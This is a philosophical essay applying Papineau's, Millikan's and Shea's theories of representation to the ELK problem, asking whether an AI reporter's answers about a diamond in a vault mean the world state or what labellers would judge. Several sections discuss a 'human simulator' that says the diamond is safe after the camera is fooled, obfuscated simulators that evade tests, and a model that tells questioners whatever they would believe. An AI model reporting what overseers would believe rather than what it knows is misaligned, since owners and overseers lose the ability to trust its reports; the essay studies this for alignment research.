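Low loss may not be the right goal even for the internal state. Training favours low loss much as natural selection favours reproduction, and Papineau denies that every desire aims at reproduction. He imagines "super-rational" beings whose only aim is to pass on their genes. People, by contrast, keep eating chocolate after they learn that it does nothing for their reproductive success. Evolution gave their ancestors simpler goals, such as food and warmth, that correlated well enough with reproduction. A reporter could likewise have a more immediate goal that correlated with low loss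 in training. A direct translator's goal might be to describe the room, and a human simulator's might be to repeat the viewer's verdict.

Neander's test doesn't settle which function is the reporter's own. Suppose a fake fools the labeller, and the reporter says "no" and receives a penalty. The reporter has failed if its specific function is to match labels, but if its function is to describe the room, it has done its part and the labeller has failed. We can't say whose failure it was without knowing how the work is divided between the reporter and the labeller, which is the point in dispute.

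### Borrowing the owner's goal

The owner's wish to keep the diamond may have had no effect on any step of training. Papineau also derives purposes from past selection, so a later wish seems not to count. If a stranger downloads a finished reporter and uses it to guard a diamond, the stranger's wish is not part of why the reporter exists or answers as it does.

The trainers' wish to know about the diamond is different, because it helps to explain why the reporter exists. Papineau accepts that codes and artificial languages get their representational purposes from conscious designers, and he compares representations to watches, whose makers design them to show the time. Suppose a watchmaker sets every new watch by an old one that is slow. We would say the new watches are wrong about the time, rather than right about what the old watch shows, even though the maker compared them only with the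 old watch. By this analogy, a reporter trained on fallible labels can still make false reports about the diamond.

However, this content is borrowed. Papineau reserves "original" representation for states that get their functions from natural selection, which he takes to include learning. In *Is Representation Rife?* he also assumes that sentences get their content from the beliefs and desires they express. If a reporter has no beliefs to express, its "yes" gets its content from the people who designed the reporter or read its answer. In the fooled-camera case, the stranger who reads "yes" and comes to believe that the diamond is safe has a false belief, whatever content the printed word has.

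Papineau suggests another way to borrow content when he discusses learning a language. Adults encourage a child who uses a word correctly and discourage mistakes. Papineau says that his own concept of arthritis may have the purpose of letting him apply the word "arthritis" as the rest of his community does. Although this purpose is to agree with other people, the concept is still a concept of arthritis. So a reporter trained to agree with people might have a concept of diamonds.

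But agreeing with how people use a word is different from agreeing with their verdicts. English speakers who mistake a fake for a diamond don't use "diamond" to mean fakes as well, and they will correct themselves when they find out. A scorer rewards agreement with the verdict even when the verdict is wrong. If the data has no errors, the reporter's history fits either kind of agreement. If the labels contain consistent mistakes, the comparison with learning a word is weaker.

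### What the owner wants

World content also requires that the owner want the diamond itself. Papineau describes a woman who keeps wanting to visit a spot in a park but can't say whether she goes for the flowers, the restful atmosphere or something else. He thinks there is still a fact about what she wants, because one of the past effects of her desire explains why she has kept it. An owner might have seen her diamond only on a screen. If her desire has lasted because she enjoys looking at the picture, a good enough recording would satisfy it, and a "yes" that serves this desire is about appearances.

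The desire to keep a diamond in an automated vault may seem to have no selection history, since few people have had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem using a wish to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. Papineau could reply that concepts get their content from their roles in older beliefs and desires and can then combine into new ones. The encyclopedia asks why, in that case, he doesn't derive the content of every belief from its concepts. This is a fair question about the theory as a whole, but it doesn't favour judgement content over world content.

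### A reporter and its user as one system

A reporter and its owner might form a single system in which the reporter supplies the information and the owner supplies the goal. Papineau once thought that states outside a system of beliefs and desires have content only relative to some larger system. A frog's signal could mean "fly" to the system that catches prey, "stomach-filler" to the system that also swallows it, and "nutrient source" to the system that digests it. He advised anyone who ascribes such contents to say which system they mean.

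This would fit the reporter rather well. "Yes" would have judgement content relative to the reporter and the scorer, and world content relative to the reporter and the owner, and neither would be its sole content.

Papineau later withdrew the claim about frogs. One can describe how catching and swallowing together fill the stomach without mentioning the signal. The signal is needed only to explain how the catching works, so it belongs to the prey-catching system and means that there is a flying insect. This solution is not available for the reporter. The frog's catching system is inside the larger ones, whereas the training set-up and the owner's security arrangements are separate systems that exist at different times, and the answer is a working part of both.

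Including the owner in the system at least helps meet a requirement that Wu (2026) sets for a rich kind of representation in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. An error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an outside observer's opinion. Nothing in a finished reporter changes when the diamond disappears, but if the system includes the owner, losing the diamond is a failure by the system's own standard. Wu allows for weaker kinds of representation, so a reporter on its own might still have one of those.

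### One equation with two unknowns

Philosophers had already proposed, without appealing to selection, that truth is what makes actions succeed. The central principle of this view, now called *success semantics*, is that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires they aim at. Papineau objects that using this principle alone is like solving a single equation with two unknowns, because it explains truth in terms of satisfied desires, whose content also needs explaining. The principle still holds if one changes the contents of beliefs and desires together in the right way.

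The principle is equally compatible with world content and judgement content. If we interpret the vault's owner as wanting the diamond to stay, and her belief as being about the diamond, then her action succeeds if her belief is true. The same holds if we interpret her as wanting viewers to judge that the diamond has stayed, and her belief as being about what viewers would judge.

Papineau replies by fixing the desire's content independently, by what selection favoured the desire for. In *Explanation in Psychology* (1990) he argues that success semantics and the teleological theory each need the other. One alternative he considers that doesn't rely on selection is Bertrand Russell's view that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and people who can't have something sometimes stop wanting it. Russell's view would also have a strange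 result for the vault, because a convincing video might end the owner's worry as effectively as a safe diamond would.

Dretske proposes that a desire is for whatever result reinforces the behaviour that led to it. Papineau objects that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate at the corner shop without coming to want visits to the shop for their own sake. People can choose a means by thinking about it, so they don't need reinforcement every time. This objection is weaker for a reporter, because its training does little except strengthen whatever produced answers that matched the labels. Dretske's proposal would make the reporter's goal a match with the label, which favours judgement content.

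Fixing the desire first therefore helps if the owner's goal counts, because her desire has its own history. But if we consider the reporter alone, this doesn't help, because we would still have to decide what training selected it for.

### When success depends on several beliefs

Another objection is that one true belief is rarely enough for an action to succeed. The trip to the fridge will fail if the door is locked, even if there is ice cream inside. Defining a belief's content as what guarantees success *provided the other beliefs are true* would use the notion of truth to explain truth. Papineau replies that we should work out the contents of all of a person's beliefs at once, like solving a set of simultaneous equations.

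Suppose an owner receives two reports, D and L, and doesn't know what they mean. She goes home for the night only if both are "yes", and she keeps her diamond if it is in the room and the door is locked. This leaves open which report is about the diamond and which is about the door. But she also brings visitors to see the diamond whenever D is "yes", whatever L is, and these visits succeed if the diamond is there. So D is about the diamond, and L is about the lock. Her background beliefs, such as the belief that visitors can see in the dark room with a torch, would further constrain what the reports mean.

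Papineau's reply works well here, and it suggests that a reporter's answers will have more definite contents if it answers many questions for people with many purposes than if it answers a single question. But those contents depend on the users' goals. If a user only cares about how things look on video, then by the same method the reports mean "the diamond appears to be there" and "the door appears to be locked".

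Success can also come by luck. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that heads for a dried-up stream and finds a pool on the way. Its belief was still false, because the belief's function was to guide the monkey to water in the stream, and it didn't. Likewise, if an owner trusts a false "yes" and a remorseful thief then returns the diamond, the "yes" is still false.

### When a false answer pays

Sometimes a false belief is useful *because* it is false. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that evolution has disposed people to believe that they won't get hurt in battle, so that they don't flinch. The belief seems to serve its purpose even when it is false. He answers that the belief has a "special" purpose, to make people fight, as well as the "normal" purpose of all beliefs, to satisfy desires, and that only the normal purpose determines content. His character Cuthbert Coward would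 rather stay unhurt than win. If the belief persuades Cuthbert to fight and he is wounded, he doesn't get what he wanted, so the normal purpose requires the belief to be true.

A reporter trained on some mistaken labels is in a similar position, because a false "yes" sometimes got a low loss. If its answers also have the normal purpose of guiding an owner who wants to keep a diamond, we can treat winning the labeller's approval as a special purpose and leave it out of the answers' content. The "yes" is then false in the fooled-camera case. But Cuthbert's belief belongs to a system that evolved to satisfy desires. If a reporter's answers have never guided anyone's actions, and its designers' wishes don't count, winning approval is their only purpose.

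## Shea: the task, the inner states and the relations they exploit

Millikan and Papineau both work out what a sign means by looking at whatever uses it. In a network where each layer feeds several others, it is hard to say what the user is. Shea's (2018) account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* doesn't require a user. He asks what a whole system achieves, and then which facts about its inner states explain how it does so. These questions apply to the predictor as well as the reporter, but they have to be answered for the predictor first, because the reporter can be a direct translator only if the predictor's states mean something.

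Shea developed the theory for unconscious states, such as those that guide a hand towards a cup. He sets aside beliefs, conscious states and anything structured like a natural-language sentence, so the theory suits activation patterns better than printed answers. The verdicts below apply his theory to the vault, which he does not discuss.

### What counts as a system's task

A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and in different relevant conditions. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder, for example, gets the food despite wind, a thin branch and a collar meant to keep squirrels out. A ball that shakes itself doesn't meet this condition, even if it reaches the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, because its shaking doesn't depend on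 any input. A process stabilises an outcome if past instances of the outcome help to explain why the system still produces it. Shea counts natural selection, learning from feedback and the survival of an organism as such processes.

Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. If someone built a robot to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up, that would be the robot's task, even though no feedback could ever have reinforced this behaviour. Success in this sense does not imply that the outcome is good, which Shea treats as a separate question in a reply to a critic.

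### From the task to the content of a state

Shea illustrates the next step with a small wheeled machine that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One of its registers correlates with the machine's position and another with the power source's position. The machine subtracts one from the other, and the difference sets the speed of its wheels. It therefore reaches the power source from any starting point, even if someone pushes it off course.

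The registers also correlate with other things. If a lamp lights the workbench from one end, the first register correlates with brightness as well as position. But the register represents position, because its correlation with position explains the machine's success directly, while its correlation with brightness explains that success only if we add that brightness varies with position.

A state F of one thing carries *correlational information* about a state G of another if P(G | F) ≠ P(G). The correlation is exploitable if it holds for a single underlying reason across some range of cases, so that a system can rely on it in new ones. Nearly every state carries a lot of correlational information. On Shea's theory, a state represents the part of this information that plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system's internal processing performs its task. The frog's signal correlates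 with small black things, but this explains feeding only with the further fact that such things tend to be food. Its correlation with nutritious flying objects explains feeding directly, so the signal represents nutritious flying objects.

Shea also offers a fallible test for finding the right correlation, which is to imagine making each candidate stronger or weaker and ask which change would most affect how often the system succeeds.

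The other relation that can give a state content is *structural correspondence*, in which relations among inner states mirror relations among things outside. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the standard example, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these links to find a short path to a goal before the rat moves.

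Structural correspondences are very easy to find, so the system must also exploit them. Williams divides this into two requirements. The system's processing must be sensitive to the inner relations, which rules out a chance match between the world and slight differences in the colour of neurons. The system's success must also depend on how good the match is. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help the frog catch prey.

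### Pixels or a diamond

Training kept whatever helped the predictor match the footage, so the predictor's learned task is to predict video. One might conclude that its inner states represent only pixels.

Shea discusses a small neural network called ALCOVE, which he supposes has been trained to sort objects into two boxes by category. Its input units correlate with features such as size and brightness, and its output units with the category. Each unit in the middle layer correlates with both a particular object and that object's category. Shea takes the middle layer to represent individual objects, although the task concerns only categories, because this best explains how the network gets from features to a box. Similarly, he takes a layer that detects three-dimensional shapes in a more elaborate network to represent properties of the objects themselves, rather than their effects on the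 network's sensors.

An invented example shows how this could apply to the predictor. Suppose the diamond is in a cabinet, and 1,000 training clips show it there before the door closes. In 100 of them, the security system's actions then open a hatch at the back and a thief takes the diamond. The door reopens before the last frame in half of all the clips, including half of those with a theft. The predictor has to predict whether the last frame will show a diamond.

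Suppose the predictor has a state *g* that is on or off and matches whether the diamond is in the cabinet 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the door reopens. Another state always matches whether the door will be open. The predictor forecasts a visible diamond only when *g* is on and the door will be open. It gets all 500 closed-door clips right and 475 of the 500 open-door clips. The table gives the predictor's score if *g* instead perfectly matched each of three conditions.

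| What *g* matches perfectly | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None of the three (*g* as described) | 975 |
| Whether the camera showed a diamond before the door closed | 950 |
| Whether the diamond is in the cabinet | 1,000 |
| Whether the last frame will show a diamond | 1,000 |

A closer match with the earlier pixels would make the predictor worse, because it would then miss every theft. But the test leaves both the diamond and the future pixels as candidates. Shea faces the same problem with ALCOVE, where a closer match with the object and a closer match with its category would improve the sorting equally. He decides between the two readings by asking which better explains the steps of the processing.

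For the predictor, on that reading, *g* represents the diamond. This explains why the predictor needs both states, and why *g* would remain useful if the door opened later or a second camera filmed the cabinet from behind. If *g* instead represented what the last frame will show, combining it with a state about the door would be pointless. Also, when the diamond stays behind a closed door, *g* is usually on although the last frame shows no diamond. So *g* can be about something in the room even though the predictor's task is only to predict video.

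The diamond affects the score only by affecting pixels, so one could object that its role is mediated. But the predictor itself computes the pixels from the diamond and the door, whereas the frog relies on small black things being food without computing that they are. Shea's verdict on ALCOVE depends on the same distinction, because an object's identity matters there only once the network has computed a category from it.

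None of this guarantees that a real predictor has a state like *g*. A network might predict the footage from regularities among pixels alone, without any state whose match with the diamond explains its success. A direct translator would then have no such state to read.

### A diamond or something that looks like one

Even if *g* represents something in the cabinet, it may not represent it as a diamond. The frog's task is to feed, which favours the content "food" over "small black thing". The predictor's task is to match footage, and a glass replica that reflected light the same way would produce the same footage. *g* may represent a stone with a certain look, by the reasoning Shea applies to the frog. That content would still be about what is in the cabinet, but it would not quite be world content.

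Distinguishing the diamond from the replica helps a predictor only if the difference sometimes affects what a camera shows. A thief might empty his bag in front of another camera, or a jeweller might test the stone on film. Training on such footage would favour separate inner states for the stolen diamond and the replica, and a translator could use those states to give the right answer.

Tampering with the camera creates another difficulty, because once the camera is replaying a recording, the diamond's location no longer affects the video. The predictor has to represent the recording, but it can neglect *g* without predicting any worse. The content of *g* would presumably stay the same, since it depends on the cases in which *g* helped, but *g* might now be wrong. For Christiano and colleagues, a wrong answer is a counterexample to a training method only if the model knows that the answer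 is wrong. They think the model most likely knows this when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event happened. This is a good reason to think the predictor knows about the tampering, but a weaker reason to think it knows where the diamond went.

### Composing two correspondences

In their footnote, Christiano and colleagues treat direct translation as composing two correspondences, one from the predictor's net to the world and one from the world to the human's net. Shea's theory could supply the first, because it links a predictor state to whatever in the world explains how that state contributes to good predictions.

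With both correspondences in hand, one can say what makes a translation correct. Let *W*(*p*) be the set of possible situations in which a predictor state *p* is accurate, and *H*(*m*) the set in which a human belief *m* is true. A translator *T* turns predictor states into human beliefs. It is correct if, for every *p*,

*W*(*p*) ⊆ *H*(*T*(*p*)),

which means that every situation that makes the predictor's state accurate also makes the translation true. If *p* places the diamond at coordinates inside the building, "the diamond is in the SmartVault" passes. If *p* only represents a stone with a certain look, "the diamond is in the SmartVault" fails, because *W*(*p*) includes situations with a glass replica. The translation should also be as specific as the condition allows, or a translator could pass by always answering "something is somewhere".

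Landau and Keren give a reason for caution about matching the two nets directly, without reference to the world, by finding states in each that are related to one another in the same way. They discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models come to organize their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating a single reality. They object that similar organization doesn't establish what any state represents. They also report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared when Gröger's group corrected for this. A match between a predictor's states and a person's concepts might likewise be an accident, or might exist only because both reflect how the footage looks.

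Shea's theory doesn't supply the second correspondence, *H*, because a person's belief about a diamond is one of the states he sets aside. *H* has to come from another theory, such as Papineau's or Millikan's.

### Models that have only ever seen text

Williams asks a similar question about large language models trained only on text. A thought experiment by Bender and Koller gives a reason to doubt that such models represent anything besides text. An octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can reply as a person would. But it has never come across a coconut, and intuitively it can't represent one.

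Williams replies that a system whose task concerns text may still exploit a match between its inner states and the world as a step towards performing that task. For example, a model that has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography might start from the actual capitals of countries and then adjust its answer away from the truth. But it might instead rely entirely on which words tend to occur together, and the task alone doesn't establish which it does. The same applies to the predictor, whose task concerns footage instead of text.

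Merullo and colleagues found that adding one particular vector to a real model's activations tended to change its answer from a country to that country's capital, so that "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Some interventions only moved the right city up the model's ranking, and 37 per cent had no effect. Williams takes this as a hint that the model's processing is sensitive to relations between its inner states, but not as proof that its success depends on those relations matching real geography.

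Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that. They found directions in two models' activations that seemed to encode latitude and longitude, and pushed the activations away from a city's true coordinates. The models then became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams has reservations because the experimenters scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models' training had only stabilised probable continuations. They also didn't test the rival explanation that the models were exploiting a match with the statistics of text.

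He proposes an experiment to compare the two explanations. The text doesn't match the world perfectly, since writers may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital. Experimenters could shift a model's activations towards one pattern or the other and see which shift improves its performance more. A similar experiment on the predictor would move its states closer to the real layout of the vault or to regularities in the footage. The right measure would be how well it predicts frames, because that was its task.

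### One training history, two routes to an answer

A direct translator and a human simulator got the same penalties for the same answers on error-free data. Their inner states can still have different contents under Shea's theory, because content also depends on how each reporter arrives at its answers.

The translator computes its answer from *g* and the predictor's other states about the room. If an engineer switched *g* from on to off, the translator's answer would change, but the simulator's would stay the same as long as the predicted video did. This is because the simulator computes its answer from the predicted frames, using steps that reproduce a labeller's reasoning. It might have a state for whether a reflection would keep a viewer from seeing the pedestal. That state would help it match the labels, but a translator that already has *g* doesn't need it.

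The simulator's later states are less obviously about the labeller, because they copy the reasoning of a person who is thinking about a diamond. What they are about depends on the task. If the task is to match the labels, reproducing the labeller's reasoning explains success whether or not the labeller is right. Inferring the diamond's location explains success only if we also assume that labellers judge correctly, so its role is mediated. If the task is to answer correctly, the roles are reversed. The simulator's later states may well then be about the room, although simulating a labeller is a rather poor way to find out about the diamond. The two reporters would still differ in their earlier states, where one reads the state of the room and the other reads the predicted frames.

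The dependence on the task also affects the translator. Shea allows one vehicle to serve two purposes. A firefly's flash signals a receptive female to other fireflies and also carries the information that a small nutritious insect is nearby. Similarly, *g* could represent the diamond for the layers that predict video. If the reporter's task is to match labels, *g* could also represent a likely "yes" from the labeller for the layers that produce the answer. So the translator can read a state that is about the diamond without its own later states being about the diamond.

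The two reporters' final answers seem to have the same content, because the reporters have the same task and, on Shea's theory, an output's content depends on how it contributes to the task. If the task is to match labels, an answer's correlation with the label explains success directly, while its correlation with the diamond explains success only because the labellers were right. Both reporters' answers then have judgement content, however differently the reporters reach them. If the task is to answer correctly, both reporters' answers have world content.

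Robustness is a weak reason to give the translator and the simulator different tasks. Shea expects the conditions in which a system produces an outcome robustly to be largely those in which the outcome was stabilised. Throughout error-free training, both reporters gave true answers *and* matched the labels, across changes in lighting and in the diamond's position. They would differ in conditions they never met in training, such as the presence of convincing fakes, where the translator would keep giving true answers and the simulator would keep agreeing with people.

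### Is matching labels really the task?

Shea's examples offer some support for treating label matching as the task. He describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile then becomes a function of the clapping, regardless of what evolution favoured. He also requires an outcome to contribute directly to a behaviour's persistence. When a macaque reaches for a grape, the arm movement and getting the grape both help reinforce the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. For a reporter, the corresponding outcome seems to be matching the label, since the training procedure computes the penalty from that match.

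Williams's account of fine-tuning supports the opposite conclusion. He imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard yet. A model that still gives "Warsaw" as the capital succeeds if its task is to continue text with probable text, and fails if its task is to answer factual questions correctly. He assigns the first task to models that have only been pre-trained. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks that fine-tuning on human feedback can give a model the second. If this applies to reporters, their task would be to answer correctly, and both reporters' answers would have world content.

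Mistaken raters are a problem for this argument too, since a rater who hadn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków". If the labels contain no errors, Williams's description of the task fits every training case, but so does describing the task as matching labels.

If both descriptions fit, the choice between them may depend on what the person explaining the reporter finds interesting. Frances Egan makes a general objection of this kind in a review of Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*. According to Shea's replies to his reviewers, she thinks that his account includes a pragmatic element he has not recognised, and that it gives contents no explanatory role. Shea anticipates part of this in the book, where he treats causal explanation as objective and argues that if it depended on our interests, every other science would have the same problem. This is a reasonable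 defence of causal explanation in general, but it doesn't help to choose between two outcomes that occurred together in every training case.

The second part of Egan's objection is also relevant to the reporter. Shea denies that a rifle's firing pin represents the pull of the trigger, because describing each push from trigger to bullet already explains everything the rifle does. One might say the same of a reporter whose only task is to match recorded labels, but it matches them across many different arrangements of the room, and a list of its numerical operations would not show what those cases have in common. For a translator, the common factor is the state of the diamond, so contents explain something even if the task is only to match labels.

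On Shea's theory, as on Millikan's, the trainers' wish to find out about the diamond can give a reporter a second task besides matching labels. Shea's example is a glow-worm that someone uses as a light-sensitive switch to turn on the heating after dark, a task unrelated to what its light evolved for. He also thinks people can confer content more directly, without a task. A database entry may represent what its programmer intends it to. If the engineers intend an output of 1 to mean that the diamond is in the room, it means that in both reporters, whatever their inner states represent.

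## Which reporter is mistaken when the camera is fooled

In the fooled-camera case, a thief has taken the diamond, but the video still looks fine. The direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If both answers have the same content, one of them must be false, and the theories disagree about which. The theories also allow the two reporters' answers to have different contents, so there are four combinations.

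| Content of the translator's "no" | Content of the simulator's "yes" | The translator's "no" is | The simulator's "yes" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| World content | World content | true | false |
| Judgement content | Judgement content | false | true |
| World content | Judgement content | true | true |
| Judgement content | World content | false | false |

Millikan's account of public language leads to the first row, because both reporters answer an English question in English. Shea's theory leads to the second if the reporters' task is to match labels. Looking at the circuits that training kept probably leads to the third, since the translator got its low loss by being right about the room and the simulator by being right about the labellers. In that case the two reporters don't contradict each other, just as a stagehand who says the magician's assistant has left the box doesn't contradict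 a colleague who says the audience thinks she is still inside. None of the theories seems to lead to the fourth row.

### The lawyer and the hoverfly

In the second row, the reporter that the ELK researchers hope to train gives the wrong answer. We would accept a similar conclusion in some other cases, which weakens what looks like a good reason to reject judgement content. Suppose a newspaper pays a lawyer to predict what juries will decide. She ignores the juries and works out from the evidence whether the accused did it. For years the juries decide correctly, so her predictions are correct too. Then she predicts an acquittal, and the jury convicts an innocent man. Her prediction was false, even though she was right about the crime. If label training gave the translator a job like hers, its "no" is also false, even though the owner would prefer it to the simulator's "yes".

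The example is clear because the newspaper asked for predictions of verdicts. ELK trainers ask people about a diamond and then score the reporter by whether it matches the people's answers, so the job they have given it is much less clear.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, discusses an animal whose job is easier to identify, the male hoverfly. He hovers in one spot and darts after passing females, but he also chases pebbles, midges and distant birds. His behaviour fits the rule "chase anything that takes up about half a degree on your retina" very reliably. Millikan calls this an "overkill rule" and denies that following it is one of the hoverfly's purposes. His ancestors reproduced only when they caught females, so his purpose is to catch females. A male that chases a bird has failed at that purpose, even if his eyes and muscles work perfectly.

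The reporter's equivalent of the overkill rule is "say yes to whatever looks convincing." The hoverfly's ancestors chased many birds and got nothing for it, but error-free training includes no convincing fakes, so the reporter was never penalized for saying "yes" to one. If the data do include fakes that misled the labellers, training rewarded those answers, as if chasing birds had sometimes led to offspring. Millikan's reasoning therefore doesn't show that the labels alone give the reporter's answers world content. That content has to come from another source, such as the public meaning of the words or the purposes of the people who use them.

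### Living with judgement content

One can also accept that the simulator's "yes" is true but deny that this makes it useful. Millikan separates functions from benefits in a similar way. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid that taste. If it eats soap and then happens to catch an infection, it acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, though the soap did it no harm. It might acquire the purpose of avoiding corn when there is nothing else to eat, and starve. The purpose is genuine, although it no longer serves the end that explains it. Likewise, a report could have a genuine truth condition and be true, but the owner who trusts it could still lose her diamond.

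This position is consistent, but it makes truth a poor goal for a reporter, because an owner who learned that all the reports were true would still have to find out what they were about.

A second option is to give inner states and printed answers different contents. The simulator's mistake would then be in the step from one to the other, since it uses an accurate state about the viewer to produce a false sentence about the diamond. This seems the most natural description of the simulator, but only if public language or the sentence's users make the printed sentence about the world. Someone who thinks that label training fixes the content of the printed answer will still say that the translator has an accurate inner state and prints a falsehood.

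The remaining option is to deny that a report has any definite meaning in cases unlike those in training. No video misled anyone during error-free training, so perhaps nothing in the reporter's history determines what its reports mean when the camera is fooled.

Millikan gives a reason to think that a history can set a standard for cases it doesn't include. Suppose no male hoverfly had ever met a female whose image crossed his retina clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase would then fit both the usual rule for intercepting females and a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the male does nothing in that range. Millikan denies that males have the purpose of following the quoverfly rule, because the exception never helped any of them catch a female, and the explanation of their success is just as good without it. She compares this to her coat,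 which keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red. She admits that her argument assumes an objective difference between natural properties and artificially constructed ones.

The same reasoning rules out a content such as "the diamond is in the room, unless someone has tampered with the camera, in which case it could be anywhere". But it doesn't help us choose between world content and judgement content, because neither is the other with an exception added. If the reporter's history doesn't settle that choice, the choice was already unsettled in training, where each answer had the same truth value under either content.

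Novelty is also too common to deprive a report of content, since every untried plan is new in some way. One could try to exclude only the cases where the diamond appears on camera for an abnormal reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to its original ELK report, describes how one might find such cases. Researchers would first explain why the predictor forecasts a visible diamond when nobody has tampered with anything. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. They would then test whether the same explanation holds for a new forecast. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the explanation fails, even if the replica matches the original atom for atom.

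A test like this could be a valuable alarm, though the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" when it proposed the idea. But it would be a mistake to use the test as a limit on content. When a cloud sets off a vervet's eagle call, the call also has an abnormal cause, and teleosemanticists want to say that it is still meaningful but false. A theory that denied content to any signal with an abnormal cause would leave little room for error, which was the problem with theories based on correlation.

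### Relying on a reporter

An owner learns less than she might expect from even a correct verdict about what a reporter means. Suppose the search procedure finds 1,000 plans whose predicted videos look good. Of these, 600 keep the diamond in the vault and 400 fool the camera. Suppose also that the predictor has the facts right every time.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for which it answers "yes" | 600 | 1,000 |
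| Share of those plans that keep the diamond | 100% | 60% |
| True answers, given world content | 1,000 | 600 |
| True answers, given judgement content | 600 | 1,000 |

Changing the content swaps the numbers of true answers but does not change the 100 and 60 per cent. The owner needs those percentages to decide whether to approve a plan. In error-free training, the share was 100 per cent for both reporters.

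Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. On that definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they would believe it if it were true but not if it were false. Demski prefers to read "would" as conditional probability. On this reading, someone who sees the first domino fall knows that the last one will, even though they would still expect the last one to fall if somebody intervened to hold it up. For the 1,000 plans, P("yes" | diamond present) is 1 for both reporters, while P("yes" | diamond gone) is 0 for the translator and 1 for the simulator. Demski argues that a high correlation between a fact and the reports of it is necessary and sufficient for trusting the reports, but he warns that a correlation in training may not last once the system is in use.

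He also considers a theory on which a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens, which would make content and reliability the same thing. He concedes that this doesn't fit how people usually talk about meaning, because it associates a statement with a cloud of probabilities rather than anything specific. The theory would also make a report's meaning depend on which plans the search procedure happened to find.

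On a historical theory, an investigator could work out much of a report's content from records, without looking inside the network. These records might include the question the labellers answered, any fakes that misled them, and the purposes of the people who used the reports. But the same records could fit both a translator and a simulator, so they wouldn't show which one training had produced.

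The Alignment Research Center draws a related distinction between two ways of explaining why a model predicts a stable image of a diamond. A "teleological" explanation is that training shaped the model to match reality, and real diamonds usually stay where they are. A "mechanistic" explanation describes how the model's weights produce the prediction from its inputs. Training affects the model's behaviour only through the weights, so it should be possible to explain any behaviour without mentioning training. The content of a report calls for a teleological explanation, but predicting what the reporter will do when someone fools the camera calls for a mechanistic one. Similarly, a weather service's founding charter may establish that its forecasts are about rain, but not how often they are right.

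Testing the reporter may not settle the matter either. Some entrants in a contest for ELK proposals hoped to identify simulators by their usefulness for predicting people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that a simulator could be obfuscated, so that it reproduces human answers but doesn't help anyone build a predictor of humans. Extracting the useful part could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. Such a simulator would pass the test, so the trainers still wouldn't know which reporter they had.

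### Honest reports and lies

Christiano and colleagues often call the direct translator honest, but the word describes how it computes its answers, so it is honest in that sense whatever the answers mean. They also point out that questions about the diamond concern objective properties of the outside world, not whether an AI is "lying", so the problem can be stated without the words "honest" and "lying".

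Their test for a failed training method is closer to the ordinary idea of a lie. It requires that the model understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. If reports have world content, the simulator's "yes" meets all three conditions in a plain case of theft, as long as the predictor represents the diamond as gone. It still isn't quite a lie, because the simulator never uses that representation. The nearest human parallel may be a company whose engineers know about a fault while its press officer, who has never spoken to them, sincerely tells customers the product is safe.

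The labeller whose answers it copies would not be lying either. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Millikan's paper, the rules for using words are a means to having many true beliefs and not too many false ones. Speakers are supposed to follow these rules even though doing so sometimes leads to false beliefs. A person who sees a perfect video of a diamond and says that the diamond is there has used the words properly but said something false.

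Given judgement content, the same test picks out the translator. Its "no" means that a viewer would not judge the diamond to be there, which is false. If the predictor also represents how a viewer would react, the model knows this, so the translator gives a false answer despite knowing better, while the simulator gives a true one. Few people would call the translator dishonest on these grounds, which suggests that the everyday notion of honesty assumes world content.

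Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a language model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. Asked whether it is completely honest, it says yes. If its answers are about what the questioner would believe, that answer is true, because the questioner would believe it.

### Truth that comes too cheaply

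*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an honest translator could still be useless. It uses the logician's notion of truth, on which a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation that assigns things to its words. The post treats the parts of the predictor's network as those things, and training as a search for an interpretation that makes the human teacher's answers true. Many interpretations besides the intended one may do this, and training might find one that assigns the predictor's representation of eggs to the word "diamond".

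A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 internal states that have nothing to do with the diamond, each on or off at random. The chance that a given state matches ten yes-or-no answers is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one of the 1,000 will match all ten. With 20 answers, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.001. But if the reporter can also answer "yes" whenever two states agree, it has 499,500 pairs to choose from, and the expected number rises to about 0.48. Giving the reporter more ways to interpret the states can therefore undo much of the benefit of adding answers.

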